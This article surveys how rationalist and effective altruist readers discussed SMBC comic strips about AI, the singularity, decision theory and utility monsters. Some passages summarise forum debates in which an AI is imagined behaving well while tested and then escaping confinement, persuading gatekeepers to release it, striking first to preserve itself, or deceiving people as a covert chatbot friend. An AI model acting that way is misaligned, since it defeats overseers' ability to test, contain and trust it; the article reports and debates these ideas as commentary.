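# Reception of Zach Weinersmith's SMBC in Rationalist and Effective Altruist Communities

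## What SMBC is and how its strips reached LessWrong

Saturday Morning Breakfast Cereal (SMBC) is a daily webcomic by the American cartoonist Zach Weinersmith, running since 2002. It usually covers science, religion, philosophy, economics, sex and parenthood, and it often jokes about artificial intelligence, ethics and the far future. People seriously interested in those last three subjects gather on a few forums and blogs, chiefly LessWrong. Since at least January 2010, they have shared SMBC strips there, used them in arguments and corrected them. Most of the record consists of short threads from 2010 to 2013, typically with about a dozen comments, so it is decent evidence of what particular readers thought but weak evidence of what anyone else did.

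The comic has few recurring characters and no fixed format, and strips run from a single panel to ten or more. A red button under each strip reveals a bonus panel, often with a second joke. SF Encyclopedia's *Weinersmith, Zach* lists AI and robot threats, invading aliens, gods and superheroes among the recurring elements, and notes that conversations with AIs, aliens or God tend to bring the human characters unwelcome news about their place in the universe. Many strips are thought experiments that take a whimsical premise and push it much too far. Moral philosophers do something similar more seriously, which may be part of why the strips spread so well among people who read moral philosophy.

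Weinersmith, born Zach Weiner in 1982, began SMBC at college as a three-panel strip about students and switched to single-panel gags later in 2002. By 2007 he could make a living from it. He told Symmetry, in *Jokes for nerds*, that at about that time he was captioning television programmes in Hollywood when he decided he wanted to understand DNA, bought a stack of textbooks, and started putting what he learned into the comic. He then took physics classes at San Jose State University and left with what he calls "three-eighths of a physics degree". He says his best ideas come while he is still learning a subject. He also says that after three remarks on a topic "people assume you know the rest of it", though LessWrong's readers did not always assume this.

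Weinersmith has also written two books with his wife, the biologist Kelly Weinersmith. *Soonish* (2017) is about emerging technologies, and *A City on Mars* (2023), a sceptical book about space settlement, won a Hugo Award. He illustrated the economist Bryan Caplan's *Open Borders* (2019) and founded the Festival of Bad Ad Hoc Hypotheses, where speakers compete to give the best serious argument for a ridiculous idea. SMBC drew about a quarter of a million visitors a day in 2012, so readers from the forums discussed here can only have been a small part of its audience.

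### The forums and their vocabulary

LessWrong is a community blog about reasoning well. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2009, and his essays were its early core. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who had written there, started the blog Slate Star Codex in 2013 and followed it with Astral Codex Ten in 2021. Readers of his blogs also have a forum on Reddit. The readers and writers of these sites are known as the rationalist community. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find out how to do the most good for others. The two groups overlap a good deal.

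Much of what LessWrong found interesting in SMBC concerned the singularity, a hypothesised point at which self-improving machines change the world faster than people can follow. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge proposed it in a 1993 essay. In his scenario, as Michael Nielsen summarises it in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?*, people build computers at least as intelligent as themselves, say, within a hundred years. Those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence until they are far ahead of humans, and the world then changes beyond recognition.

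The argument depends on the middle step. Harris gives the reasoning for it in an EA Forum summary of the philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis*: a system that has improved itself once is better equipped to do so again, and the process might repeat many times, perhaps very fast. Some people use "singularity" more loosely. LessWrong's wiki describes an "Accelerating Change" school, whose members extrapolate the exponential growth of computing power, internet speeds and the like. Using this approach, the inventor Ray Kurzweil puts the singularity in 2045.

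The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a research group close to early LessWrong and now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the self-improving machine in mind. It worried that a very capable system whose goal left people out could destroy them without hating them, as a builder who drains a pond kills the frogs. Early writers used "Friendly AI" to mean AI that pursues what people actually want, and researchers now call the problem of building it alignment. When LessWrong readers discussed a strip from another webcomic in *The Singularity in Dinosaur Comics*, one complained that the strip left out Friendly AI, "which is what really sets SIAI apart" from other groups interested in the subject.

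### A post of its own, or a line on the Open Thread

In January 2010, dclayh linked to that day's SMBC strip in a top-level LessWrong post, *Comic about the Singularity*, praising the comic and reminding readers to look at the bonus panel. One reader immediately objected that the link belonged on the Open Thread, a running page for things too minor for their own post. Another disagreed, saying they would probably have missed it there because comments sank so quickly. A third liked the change of pace after several days of heavy posts. Nobody knew of a formal rule about which links merited a post, and one reader who had yet to write a first post hoped the voting system was good enough to make a rule unnecessary.

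Nine months later, on 2 October 2010, *The Singularity in the Zeitgeist* opened as a place for such links. It was meant to be a central clearing house for popular culture references to the singularity, Friendly AI, life extension and related subjects. It gave public relations as the reason, saying it was important to "keep tabs on" how the wider culture presented these ideas. It asked contributors for a link and a few sentences on the connection, including whether the treatment was serious or made the idea "an object of ridicule".

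The 49 comments cover a range of popular culture, including an episode of the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory* in which Sheldon plans to stay alive until about 2060 so that he can upload his mind, the cancelled television series *Caprica*, and a few strips of the webcomic xkcd. SMBC stands out for the number of strips cited. One commenter complained of "too many SMBC comics to get all of them in one post" and offered four recent ones. The first explained the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why nobody has seen any aliens) by wireheading, the direct stimulation of a brain's pleasure centres. Another made fun of ageing believers in the singularity. A long list of strips by number follows, each with a line of comment.

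The list identifies strips by the running count used on SMBC's website. It places #2305, the Superman strip that effective altruists later argued over, among strips about societies that fail to reach abundance. SMBC #1293 appeared on 22 September 2008. Counting from there at one strip a day, the 29 entries for recent comics, #2041 to #2418, cover roughly October 2010 to October 2011, so the list took its final form about a year after the thread opened. Another 15 entries, headed "Older comics", reach back to #83.

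### What the catalogue made of the strips

The catalogue's 44 entries cover 55 strips. It includes 32 of the 378 strips from #2041 to #2418, or about one in twelve, but only 23 of the 2,040 earlier strips, 17 of them from the second thousand. This fits Weinersmith's account that the comic grew more scientific after 2007, though it would also fit a catalogue made by someone who followed new strips closely and remembered old ones less well.

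Of the entries, 35 connect a strip with an idea or assumption without complaint, 4 fault the strip outright, 3 amount to "No comment" and 1 expresses uncertainty about the joke. The remaining entry, for #2290, reads "mocks the absurd idea that medical expert systems could be effective". Expert systems are programs that reach a diagnosis from coded rules. LessWrong's writers tended to think well of such programs, so the line is probably sarcastic, which would make it a fifth complaint.

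Most of the 35 entries describe a strip neutrally, so the list should not be read as praise. For example, #2418 "involves prediction markets" and #693 "references immortality". Two note only what a strip assumes about future lifespans. The reader was also looking for connections, so strips without one would not have been listed. Still, the range is striking for a gag comic, and several entries touch on ideas that LessWrong treated as central.

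The reader filed strip #1570 under Goodhart's law and "the difference between maximizing expected utility and expectation of utility". Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good one once people aim at it. For example, a school that rewards teachers for test scores will get better scores but not necessarily better-educated children. The second idea is closely related. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and an action's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Maximising expected utility means looking for the action with the highest total, using honest probabilities. A person who maximises their own expectation of utility only needs to believe that the total is high, which they can do by distorting the probabilities. For example, a man with a worrying lump can avoid seeing a doctor so that he can keep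 expecting to be healthy.

The entry for #2401 is "a paradox of causal decision theory". Under that theory, an agent should consider only what its choice will cause. The reader did not specify the paradox, but the best known is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1,000 in an open box. It has also put $1,000,000 in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Your choice cannot change what is already in the boxes, so a causal decision theorist takes both and gains an extra $1,000 whatever the closed one holds. Yet people who reason this way nearly always leave with $1,000, far less than the $1,000,000 that people who take only the closed box receive.

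If the predictor is right with probability p, one-boxers average p × $1,000,000 and two-boxers average (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. One-boxers average more once p exceeds 0.5005, so the predictor only has to be slightly better than chance. Yudkowsky's answer was timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the result of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning is carried out, including inside the predictor, and so takes one box. The catalogue links #83 to "TDT" and #2123 to "timeless reasoning".

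Strip #2286 "portrays an almost-Friendly optimization process". On LessWrong, an optimisation process is anything that steers the world towards outcomes that rank high by some standard, and it is Friendly if that standard matches what people want. An almost-Friendly process is alarming because a powerful optimiser will sacrifice whatever its standard omits for a little more of what it includes, and one omission may be enough to spoil the result. This is Goodhart's law again, with a much stronger optimiser. The strip had its own LessWrong thread, as did #2124, the hostile-robot strip.

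The complaints are narrow for a thread about public relations. According to the list, #1636 and possibly #1889 "uncritically incorporate the false dichotomy of 'certain' and 'uncertain' knowledge". The objection relies on LessWrong's standard practice of treating beliefs as probabilities. Under Bayes' rule, the odds on a claim after new evidence equal the odds before it, multiplied by how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Someone 99% sure holds odds of 99 to 1. Evidence ten times more likely if the claim is false cuts those to 9.9 to 1, or about 91%. Someone who is strictly certain holds infinite odds, which no ordinary evidence can change. So on this view almost nothing should be called "certain", and "uncertain" covers both a coin toss and the sun's rising tomorrow.

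The reader also faulted three other strips: #2175 for confusion about free will, #2211 for the same confusion and for confusion about quantum effects in the brain, and #1828 because it "appears to get quantum entanglement badly wrong". Three of the four complaints contain the word "uncritically". The reader was bothered that Weinersmith had used a common error as the premise of a joke, though he may well have known better and needed the premise. The reader did not object in any of the four complaints to mockery of the singularity or its believers, although the thread's readers had been asked to note such mockery.

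Another exchange in the thread shows how loose the matching could be. A commenter wrote that the previous day's SMBC presented "SIAI-style uFAI fears" (fears of unfriendly AI) as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Someone answered, "That's quite a stretch." The reply was that the strip did seem to assume a malevolent machine, where indifference was likelier, but was still a comic about a self-improving superhuman intelligence that destroys humanity. Both had a point, since the strip combined SIAI's plot with a Hollywood motive, and a reader who knew SIAI's argument could fill in what was missing.

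### The wrenches

The question of whether anyone else could supply it came up over #2460, "A Short History of Tool Use", which, judging by its number, dates from about December 2011. In the first of the strip's four stages, a person takes a wrench to a rock. In the second, the person works on a tower with several wrenches linked together, and in the third, they turn the linked wrenches on their own head. In the last, the wrenches form a loop and the human is gone. Read with the singularity in mind, the strip shows people using tools, then using tools on other tools to build bigger things, then starting to improve themselves, until finally the tools improve one another with nobody holding them. The text behind the red button places Reddit "somewhere between 2 and 3".

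A LessWrong reader who saw the link was unimpressed, and thought the strip only alluded to self-improving AI and would confuse people who had not already met the concept. That seems right, since the joke depends on noticing who is missing from the final stage. It also suggests that a popular comic is unlikely to spread the idea by itself, at least when the joke is this compressed.

LessWrong users earn points, called karma, when others vote for what they post, and an SMBC strip on a favourite theme was an easy way to earn some. Another reader "sort of" liked seeing people collectively downvote such posts, as a check on the attitude that someone was bound to post the strip and "I might as well get the free karma", but claimed not to care much either way. The newcomer of January 2010 had hoped for roughly this remedy, with votes instead of a rule, but it did not end the practice. *SMBC about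 Eliezer*, a later LessWrong post, consists of a strip, a link to its source and the caption "Yet another AI alignment problem".

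## Strips about the singularity, hostile robots and chatbots

In January 2010, dclayh shared and praised SMBC's singularity strip but added that Weinersmith had obviously missed "the proper Eliezer essay(s)" about how people would live after the singularity. The comment places the strip after the singularity, and the thread's readers said almost nothing else about its plot. dclayh did not name the essays, but the likeliest candidates are Yudkowsky's Fun Theory series, finished about a year earlier, which discussed what would make life worth living once technology could meet every need. Yudkowsky argued, roughly, that people would still want hard things to do, and that a future that simply handed them every prize would be badly designed, like a video game that opened on the victory screen. If the strip made life after the singularity look empty or absurd, as jokes about utopia often do, a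 reader of Yudkowsky could answer that it had only made fun of a poor version of that life.

Nobody took up the complaint. One reader thought the comic "quite (half unintentionally) insightful", another wrote "SMBC rocks", and several went on to recommend other webcomics. Readers were harsher about a singularity strip from Pictures for Sad Children. It made one "facepalm pretty damn hard". Another had seen it quoted for some time on TV Tropes, a wiki about storytelling conventions, and had finally added a dissenting quotation there. So these readers did care what the public picked up from webcomics, even though they were lenient with SMBC.

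### The hostile robot

SMBC got a less favorable reception a year later. In mid-January 2011, a reader reposted a strip about a machine that turns on humanity. The LessWrong post was titled *Image* and subtitled "Another uninformed perspective on risks from AI (humor)". The strip is almost certainly #2124, since the catalogue in *The Singularity in the Zeitgeist* links that number to a LessWrong thread, and the number fits the date to within a couple of weeks.

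Judging from readers' remarks, the plot is that a superhuman machine destroys humanity, partly because people fear such machines. The catalogue's compiler also saw "a malicious simulator intervening in reality", someone who runs our world as a computer simulation and wants the disaster to look like humanity's fault.

The strip spread quickly. By 16 January LessWrong also had threads called "SMBC self-fulfilling prophecy" and "UFAI Web Comic", apparently about the same strip, and one reader deleted a duplicate post after its only commenter asked them to. On the same day Danaylov (2011), in *Change of Plans*, shared a cartoon about killing all humans that had been circulating among transhumanists, who hope to enhance human beings through technology. He did not say who drew it, so it is unclear whether it was the SMBC strip. He disliked the popular assumption that a sentient AI would try to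 exterminate us, but he had read the cartoon a dozen times and laughed every time.

The LessWrong poster complained that most people have heard of dangers from AI but shrug them off, or fail to see why danger would be "the rule rather than an exception". The poster argued that telling the public that risks exist would therefore achieve little, and that SIAI needed to explain what the risks were. The poster thought strips like this one could help measure the "inferential distance" between SIAI and its audience, the number of reasoning steps the audience was missing.

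The first reader to reply rejected the premise, taking the strip as a parody of science fiction about rebellious robots and "probably not an attempt to comment on what scenarios are plausible as real futures". The reader added that Weinersmith was very smart and would easily grasp the real issues. Another reader suspected that he already knew them. This second reader argued that fiction writers leave out realism for the sake of plot, humour or brevity, and that it is silly to attribute the result to stupidity. The same reader found it "a bit unkind" of Yudkowsky to have written that an artist who drew an alien attracted to human women probably never thought to ask whether an alien would find them attractive.

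The parody defence seems right about Weinersmith, because a joke is poor evidence of what its author believes. It answers the poster less well, because the poster mostly wanted to know about the audience. A parody works only if people recognise its target, and they recognised the robot that hates us, which was much more familiar than SIAI's indifferent machine.

The thread contained one slight piece of evidence about the audience. A reader reported that a "highly intelligent" friend had shared the strip on Facebook as "Reason #217 why the singularity isn't that big of a thing", and wondered how to correct him concisely without linking to LessWrong. Someone suggested "Webcomics aren't real", as a summary of Yudkowsky's essay on fictional evidence, which describes the error of treating a made-up story as if it showed what would happen in reality. That is a fair answer, but it applies equally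 to anyone who would use the strip as a warning. The friend may also have been joking, given the number 217.

The exchange did show that LessWrong's readers had trouble explaining themselves briefly. The poster complained that until recently a newcomer had to read many papers, or all of Yudkowsky's long essay sequences, to see why SIAI deserved support. A few shorter pieces had now appeared, including Nielsen's essay on the singularity and a post by the blogger Michael Anissimov, and the poster wanted someone to combine them. Another reader expected that after telling people about the risks, you would also have to convince them that they had not known it all along.

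### Are human-built minds a random draw?

The poster's phrase about the rule and the exception set off the longest argument in the thread. The phrase relies on an idea from Yudkowsky's essays that very few of all possible minds would value what people value, so a powerful mind picked at random would almost certainly be dangerous.

A sceptic called this "a bit of an old chestnut". By the same reasoning, computer programs would normally crash or loop forever, since most possible programs do. The software that people use behaves differently because programmers do not choose it at random. Another reader, SarahC, argued that any AI that exists in 2050 will descend from programs designed by humans, who tend to put something of themselves into what they make. Anyone who claims that such an AI is unlikely to share human values therefore has to show that values are harder to pass on than, say, the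 likeness of a human face.

Another objection was that the picture assumes a particular way of describing minds, with one bit for each possible feature, and that a different description might lead to a different conclusion. The chance of getting a safe mind depends much less on the size of the space than on how many features have to be right and how reliably people can get them right. Suppose that a mind is safe only if it matches people on 20 yes-or-no features. If each feature is a coin toss, the chance of a safe mind is one in 2^20, or about one in a million. If designers get each feature right 99% of the time, independently, the chance is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 90% per feature, it falls to 12%.

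The thread's readers then argued about reliability, starting with SarahC's example of faces. One answered that almost anyone can doodle a face and many people can draw a recognisable individual, but hardly anyone can reliably capture human values. That is some evidence that values are harder to transmit. Someone replied that people build values into objects all the time, since an airbag reflects the wish not to die in a crash and a planed plank reflects the wish not to get splinters.

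The first reader accepted these as isolated values that serve a particular purpose, but had meant something more comprehensive. The other side thought isolated values could achieve a lot. A liquidiser, for example, only needs to stop when someone takes the lid off. Cars serve the values of drivers and pedestrians poorly because they are "too stupid to know how to behave", and smarter cars should do better. On this view, if most machines are like this, diverting money away from rapid AI development would itself do harm.

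Their opponent was willing to grant even that, provided everything people care about is either understood well enough to write down or implicit in the task, as not crashing is implicit in driving somewhere. The disagreement seems to depend mainly on whether that condition holds. A self-driving car that ignores passengers' safety does its task badly, and its makers will notice. But a system that does its task very well while damaging something nobody thought to mention may look like a success for quite a while.

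SarahC later set out the argument as a series of rejoinders. Some people think a superintelligent machine must be wise and good. The standard answer is that a mind could be brilliant and care only about making paperclips. SarahC responded by asking whether humans were likely to build such a mind. If humans and Vogons (the alien bureaucrats of *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*) both built AIs, each AI would probably be a little more like its makers. SarahC added that the human-built one might still be dangerous. Another reader agreed that the two would probably differ somewhat, but said this did not imply safety.

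SarahC's point has held up. Developers now train chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing, which is very far from a blind draw, and the results are recognisably like us in many ways. The reply has held up too, since a system can understand human values very well without acting on them.

### Can people test AI safely?

A defender of SIAI conceded that random sampling made no sense but said "that isn't the argument". The defender argued that most programs work only after a lot of debugging, but the makers of a program capable of "FOOM", LessWrong's word for extremely rapid self-improvement, might not get the chance to debug it, so it would have to work exactly right on the first try. The defender compared this to a dartboard on which the inner bullseye wins a great prize and the outer bullseye kills everybody. The defender said this would be alarming even if the throws weren't random,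 and that nobody should play until they are "really really really good".

The sceptic thought this ignored how people develop software. Developers run a program inside a test harness, which restrains it while they test it. The idea that nobody could do this with machine intelligence seemed to the sceptic "one of the more screwed-up ideas to come out of the SIAI". SIAI's supporters often cited the AI box experiments, in which Yudkowsky played a confined AI and persuaded some human gatekeepers to let him out. The sceptic thought these had little relevance, because "You don't build your test harness out of humans." The sceptic argued that many people and machines together could build strong prisons with adjustable security. Developers would have to avoid permanent setbacks, but they could rehearse, and could recover from most other mistakes.

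The defender replied that containing the AI is not enough, because it also has to interact safely with the outside world, and do so enough for its makers to judge whether it is friendly. The defender also worried that a designer who did not see why most minds would be unfriendly might never bother to build a secure harness. The sceptic proposed restoring the AI to factory settings between tests, so that it could not connect its actions with their consequences, and thought that building the harness would be the harder part.

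A reset would stop a system from learning across tests, but a clever system could still work out within a single test that it was being tested, and behave well until it was out. The defender's case, however, requires self-improvement so fast that developers get no useful practice on weaker systems, and nobody in the thread gave much reason to expect this. The two sides disagreed less than they seemed to. When a reader asked whether the sceptic just thought fewer errors were unrecoverable than SIAI did, the sceptic replied only that people would be able to practise in a sandbox.

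In a smaller argument about the strip itself, one reader thought it showed a real risk, since people who assume that AIs will be hostile guarantee that they will be. Another asked, "Guarantees how?" and argued that a properly Friendly AI would stay Friendly whatever the public expected. The first reader compared AIs to dogs, which people treat according to what they expect, and suggested that an AI that valued its own survival above human life might strike first at people who feared it. Others answered that such an AI would probably wipe out humanity anyway once it was strong enough, and that each side could threaten the other only briefly, if at all.

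This is a weak argument about self-defence. But nobody in the thread considered that fear of machines could affect a chatbot's behaviour through its training on human writing, which includes stories about murderous machines. How much that matters is unclear, but it makes the strip's premise less silly than it looked in 2011.

### Chatbots that pass as friends

Scott Alexander used an SMBC strip in an early 2023 Astral Codex Ten post about chatbot propaganda. He was not much worried that chatbots would write disinformation in bulk, because people already write more of it than anyone reads, and its effect is limited by how much reaches readers. He took two scenarios from the blogger Philosophy Bear more seriously. In the milder one, chatbots reply to people's posts and message them privately, patiently arguing them out of their views. In the worse one, half of a person's online friends are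 secretly bots that are good company for months and occasionally mention, say, a grandmother who died right after a vaccination.

Alexander expected this to happen very little, if at all. He wrote that well-known bloggers already deal with strangers who feign friendship to win their support, and that they cope by talking mainly to people they or their acquaintances know. If bots became a serious nuisance, social media companies would have strong reasons to require proof of humanity or a small payment. Deception could also backfire badly, since he would never buy Pepsi again if he learned that a friend he had known for a year was a chatbot run by the company. He thought most such bots would promote cryptocurrency scams anyway. If propaganda bots did catch on, he thought they would probably help established opinion more than dissent, because established opinion has more people and money behind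 it.

The comics, one from xkcd and one from SMBC, come near the end of Alexander's post. The passage that follows them, reproduced in *XKCD*, an index of the blog's mentions of that webcomic, opens with the question "How seriously should we take these comics?" Alexander answered that the worse chatbots are as friends and debating partners, the less there is to worry about, and the better they are, "the more upside there could be". He declined to speculate about how this would work in detail. The SMBC strip may be the one linked in *SMBC Has AI and Social Media Figured Out*, a December 2022 post on a law professors' blog at Reason.

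The trade-off does not settle much. In the worse scenario, people believe the bots about the grandmother because the bots are good friends nearly all the time. The benefit and the danger both grow as the bots improve, and Alexander gave no reason to think that the benefit grows faster, so his case depends on the filters and the backlash.

He was 95% confident that if he asked his readers in 2030, fewer than 10% would say that they had had a good friend for more than a month who turned out to be a chatbot, or who they strongly suspected was one. He also gave an 85% chance that the median reader would estimate that secret chatbots made up 5% or less of the accounts they followed on Twitter, and a 60% chance that the estimate would be 1% or less.

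There is little direct evidence on the 95% forecast so far. The nearest case is probably from Reddit. In April 2025 the moderators of r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, disclosed that University of Zurich researchers had spent months posting AI-written comments there under invented identities. This resembles Alexander's milder scenario and shows that his filters can fail in a forum that welcomes arguments from strangers, but it is not evidence about friendships lasting a month. Nor are people who knowingly keep a chatbot as a companion, because the forecast is about deception.

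The forecast is also flawed in Alexander's favour. Someone who never suspected a bot would answer "no" in his survey, so his prediction could be judged correct even if the worse scenario had come true.

### "Align", and what Weinersmith thinks

The strip "Align" got a much simpler reception on LessWrong. The poster copied it with its bonus panel, inferred from the sharing buttons on SMBC's site that Weinersmith allowed this, linked to the page where readers can support him, and recommended following him for his occasional comics about AI and robots. In the hover text, the plan is to "create new bigotries faster than they can learn to live in harmony". If "they" are the machines, the joke is that people stay safe by keeping AIs prejudiced against one another. This is close to a serious idea, since anyone who uses some AI systems to monitor others needs them not to conspire. The poster did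 not discuss that idea or correct anything in the strip.

Weinersmith's own views on AI risk are hard to find. In 2024 he gave a long interview to 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation, but it was about space settlement. He had once been enthusiastic about the idea but had become sceptical. He may be similarly sceptical of grand claims about AI, though this is only a guess.

Weinersmith often draws strips about AI. Between 27 September and 21 October 2026 he posted at least six tagged "ai", or about one in four of his daily comics: SMBC's *Paradox* (2026), *Equations*, *Prompt*, *Break*, *Reactions* and *Future*. The hover text of *Paradox* describes him as "siding with machines since well before they were about to annihilate us", but this is a joke and not evidence of how likely he thinks annihilation is. For *Future* he wondered how long it would be until each of the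 things pictured "can be one-shotted", meaning that an AI could do it from a single request. He wrote that joke for readers who use these systems, which he could hardly have assumed of his readers in 2011.

The recent reactions that are easiest to find are brief and come from outside the rationalist and EA forums. In *How AI Reporting Works*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, Liberman (2021) called an SMBC strip about news coverage of AI "somewhat unfair, but still funny", and a commenter asked what was unfair about it. In *PhD-level intelligence?*, Liberman (2026) reposted another AI strip without adding an opinion. Weinersmith comes closest to answering readers who thought he had not read enough about the subject in that strip's hover text, where he wrote that it is the kind of joke you make before realising that people in the field have "probably been saying it verbatim for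 20 years".

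## The Felix strip and the problem of maximising happiness

In 2012 Weinersmith drew a strip in which people tell a very capable AI to maximise happiness. The AI finds a man called Felix, who gets more pleasure from each new thing than from the last. It puts the rest of humanity in chain gangs to build pyramids for him and forbids them to kill themselves. A LessWrong post about the strip drew 113 comments. The hostile-robot strip had annoyed some readers as a caricature of AI risk, but this one's readers mostly argued about what the AI was maximising and whether their own moral views would justify putting them in the chain gangs.

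Felix is a utility monster, a kind of character that the philosopher Robert Nozick invented in 1974 as an objection to utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most happiness overall. If an apple gives an ordinary person 1 unit of pleasure and gives the monster 100, however many it has already eaten, a utilitarian should give the monster every apple. Nozick wrote that the theory seems to require "that we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Utilitarians normally avoid such conclusions because most people enjoy a tenth apple less than the first, so sharing apples produces more happiness than giving them all to one person, but this doesn't hold for the monster, which enjoys every apple as much as the first.

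Existential Comics, a webcomic about philosophy, also used the utility monster, turning it into a pun about a creature that loves destroying pipes, with an explanation printed underneath. Weinersmith changed the idea more substantially by having people give the goal to a machine. Someone who dislikes Nozick's conclusion can give up utilitarianism, but the people in the strip have already handed the goal over. Defending utilitarianism against Nozick would not help them much, because even if the theory is true, whoever wrote the goal presumably did not intend this outcome.

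### Average or total?

The LessWrong post described the AI as "average-utility-maximizing". One reader objected that it was maximising the total, and another explained that it measured happiness as the average multiplied by the population, which is the total. Both were right, although the difference does not matter while the population is fixed. Suppose Felix and 1,000 other people each have 10 units of happiness, for a total of 10,010. The AI then puts the others to work, which lowers them to 5 units each and raises Felix to 8,010. The total rises to 13,010 and the average from 10 to about 13, so the change is an improvement by either measure, even though 1,000 of the 1,001 people are worse off.

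Maximising the total and maximising the average lead to different choices once the AI can change how many people there are. If everyone else dies and Felix stays at 8,010, the average rises from 13 to 8,010 but the total falls by 5,000. Dmytry, one of the most active commenters, therefore expected an average maximiser to kill everyone except Felix. It might wait until the pyramids were finished, though, because killing a worker raises the average only if the worker's own happiness, plus whatever the work adds to Felix's, is less than the average. Each worker has 5 units and, if all contribute equally, adds 8 to Felix's. The sum of 13 is just above the average of 12.997, so killing one worker would make the average very slightly lower.

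An AI that maximises total happiness keeps alive anyone whose existence raises the total. Even a worker whose life is miserable enough to count as −5 raises it by 3 if their work adds 8 to Felix's happiness. This would explain the ban on suicide. One reader thought the ban and the caption on a graph made the AI's goal clear.

Dmytry also thought that a total maximiser would clone Felix, or clone everyone else if Felix's happiness grew faster than his resources. Another reader replied that everyone had this wrong, because if happiness compounds, giving everything to one Felix produces the most. Suppose his happiness is the square of the number of pyramids he has. One Felix with 10 pyramids has 100 units of happiness, while two with 5 each have only 50 in total. So the reply is right about dividing a fixed stock of pyramids, but cloning everyone else would still increase happiness, since more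 builders would mean more pyramids. Cloning Felix might also increase it, if two Felixes could enjoy the same pyramids.

One reader pointed out that being cloned might upset Felix. Dmytry answered that the AI need not tell him. The reader thought this would be very hard to hide, and said the AI could simply lock Felix in an illusory world or stimulate his pleasure centres directly. Unless something prevented that, the reader wrote, the comic "doesn't make much sense". Dmytry later proposed giving the workers a drug that would make them happy for Felix. In the example above, a drug that brought them back from 5 units to 10 would add 5,000 to the total.

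ArisKatsaris, who did much of the arguing on the other side, replied that this was the familiar problem of wireheading and no longer had much to do with Felix. That is a fair point about the thought experiment, but wireheading matters for AI because a competent happiness maximiser would probably drug everybody rather than put them in chain gangs. The strip's AI is powerful enough to enslave humanity, yet it oddly chooses a poor way to maximise happiness.

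### Torture, dust specks and Felix

The longest quarrel began when a commenter called Thomas connected Felix with a question Yudkowsky had asked on an earlier blog: is it worse for one person to be horribly tortured for fifty years, or for 3^^^3 people each to get a speck of dust in the eye? The number 3^^^3 is a tower of 3s about 7.6 trillion levels high, with each 3 the exponent of the one below. Yudkowsky chose the torture over the specks. If a speck is bad at all, and harms to different people add up, then enough specks are worse than any finite amount of torture. Even if the torture is a trillion trillion times as bad as one speck, 3^^^3 specks are far more than enough.

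Thomas found this monstrous and thought that anyone who accepted it also had to serve Felix, because if Felix is happy enough, his happiness outweighs the misery of billions of people just as the specks outweigh the torture. "What's the fundamental difference between those two cases?" he asked. ArisKatsaris and at least one other reader accepted the torture but rejected serving Felix. ArisKatsaris objected to Thomas's claim that people who accepted only the torture also supported serving Felix.

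FAWS, another commenter, replied that the two cases differ in nearly every detail. The dust-speck dilemma weighs one harm against another, while the Felix case weighs harm against pleasure. The single person with a lot at stake is the victim in the dust-speck dilemma but the beneficiary in the Felix case, so it would be more natural to compare Felix with the torture victim and use his case as an argument against choosing the specks. FAWS did not endorse that argument either, and thought the real problem with Felix was that rewarding him gives everyone a reason to make themselves like him. That is a practical problem, but it does not explain why serving Felix still seems wrong if he was born that way.

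An anonymous commenter set out the four possible pairs of answers, with a rule that would produce each.

| Serve Felix? | Torture the one person? | What wins |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The majority |
| Yes | No | The minority |
| Yes | Yes | Mean happiness |
| No | No | Minimum happiness |

The last row assumes that a deposed Felix is still happier than a typical person with a speck in the eye, or is dead and no longer counts. The table shows that the two answers are logically independent, but it supports ArisKatsaris only weakly, because "the majority wins" is a bad moral rule. Thomas asked whether a large group of sadists could be entitled to torture someone slowly, and a strict majority rule would allow it.

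A better rule for that row limits how much one person's happiness can count. ArisKatsaris suggested that happiness might have an upper limit, like a percentage, and another reader suggested counting each further increase in a person's happiness for less, so that the total value of that person's happiness approaches a ceiling. For example, let h units of happiness count as 100h/(h + 100), which never reaches 100. The total is then 9,100 at the start, when everyone has 10 units. After the AI enslaves the others, Felix's 8,010 units count for about 99 and the total is only about 4,860, so the AI should leave people alone. This rule doesn't limit how much harm to many people can add up, so the specks still outweigh the torture. Thomas was therefore wrong that the first view commits anyone to the second.

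The reader who suggested the ceiling also acknowledged that it would sacrifice one person's unimaginable happiness to bring someone else slightly closer to normal. Under the formula above, it would be worth taking 4,005 units from Felix to give 2 units to a person who has 10. Many people may find this trade acceptable.

Thomas had a cleverer argument, which readers voted down heavily. Suppose every pyramid Felix does not get causes him as much pain as a dust speck in the eye, and he is missing 3^^^3 pyramids. A ceiling on happiness no longer helps, because it doesn't limit suffering. Someone who adds up pains without limit, within one life as well as across many, seems committed to building the pyramids. They could limit how bad one life can get, but then torturing a person who is already near that limit would hardly count.

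But this Felix has gone from being the happiest man alive to being closer to what the philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell calls a negative utility monster, a being with immensely negative wellbeing. In *Num Nums* (2021), a post announcing a paper on the subject, Chappell argues that giving such a being significant relief plausibly should outweigh smaller harms to others. He explains the difference between the two monsters with the prioritarian idea that benefits matter more when their recipient is worse off. Thomas's second argument therefore works against some people who choose the torture, but it does so by making Felix much more deserving of help.

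### Other ways out

One reader thought that people object to Felix only because they cannot imagine how happy he is. Another was "perfectly ok" with not caring about him that much. Chappell later made the first reader's point more carefully in *Negative Utility Monsters* (2018), which suggests that if the outcome does not seem good, we may not be imagining enough happiness to outweigh everyone else's suffering. This may answer Nozick's objection to utilitarianism, but if anything it makes the strip more worrying, because an AI that compares totals does not need to imagine the happiness it is adding up.

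The second reader's indifference came up again in comments on *Humans are utility monsters*, another LessWrong post. One commenter accepted that the monster has enormous utility from its own point of view, but asked why that should affect how much anyone else values it. It doesn't have to if people are free to choose what they care about, but they could then disregard the specks or the torture victim in the same way. The AI in the strip doesn't have that choice, because it has been instructed to count everyone's happiness.

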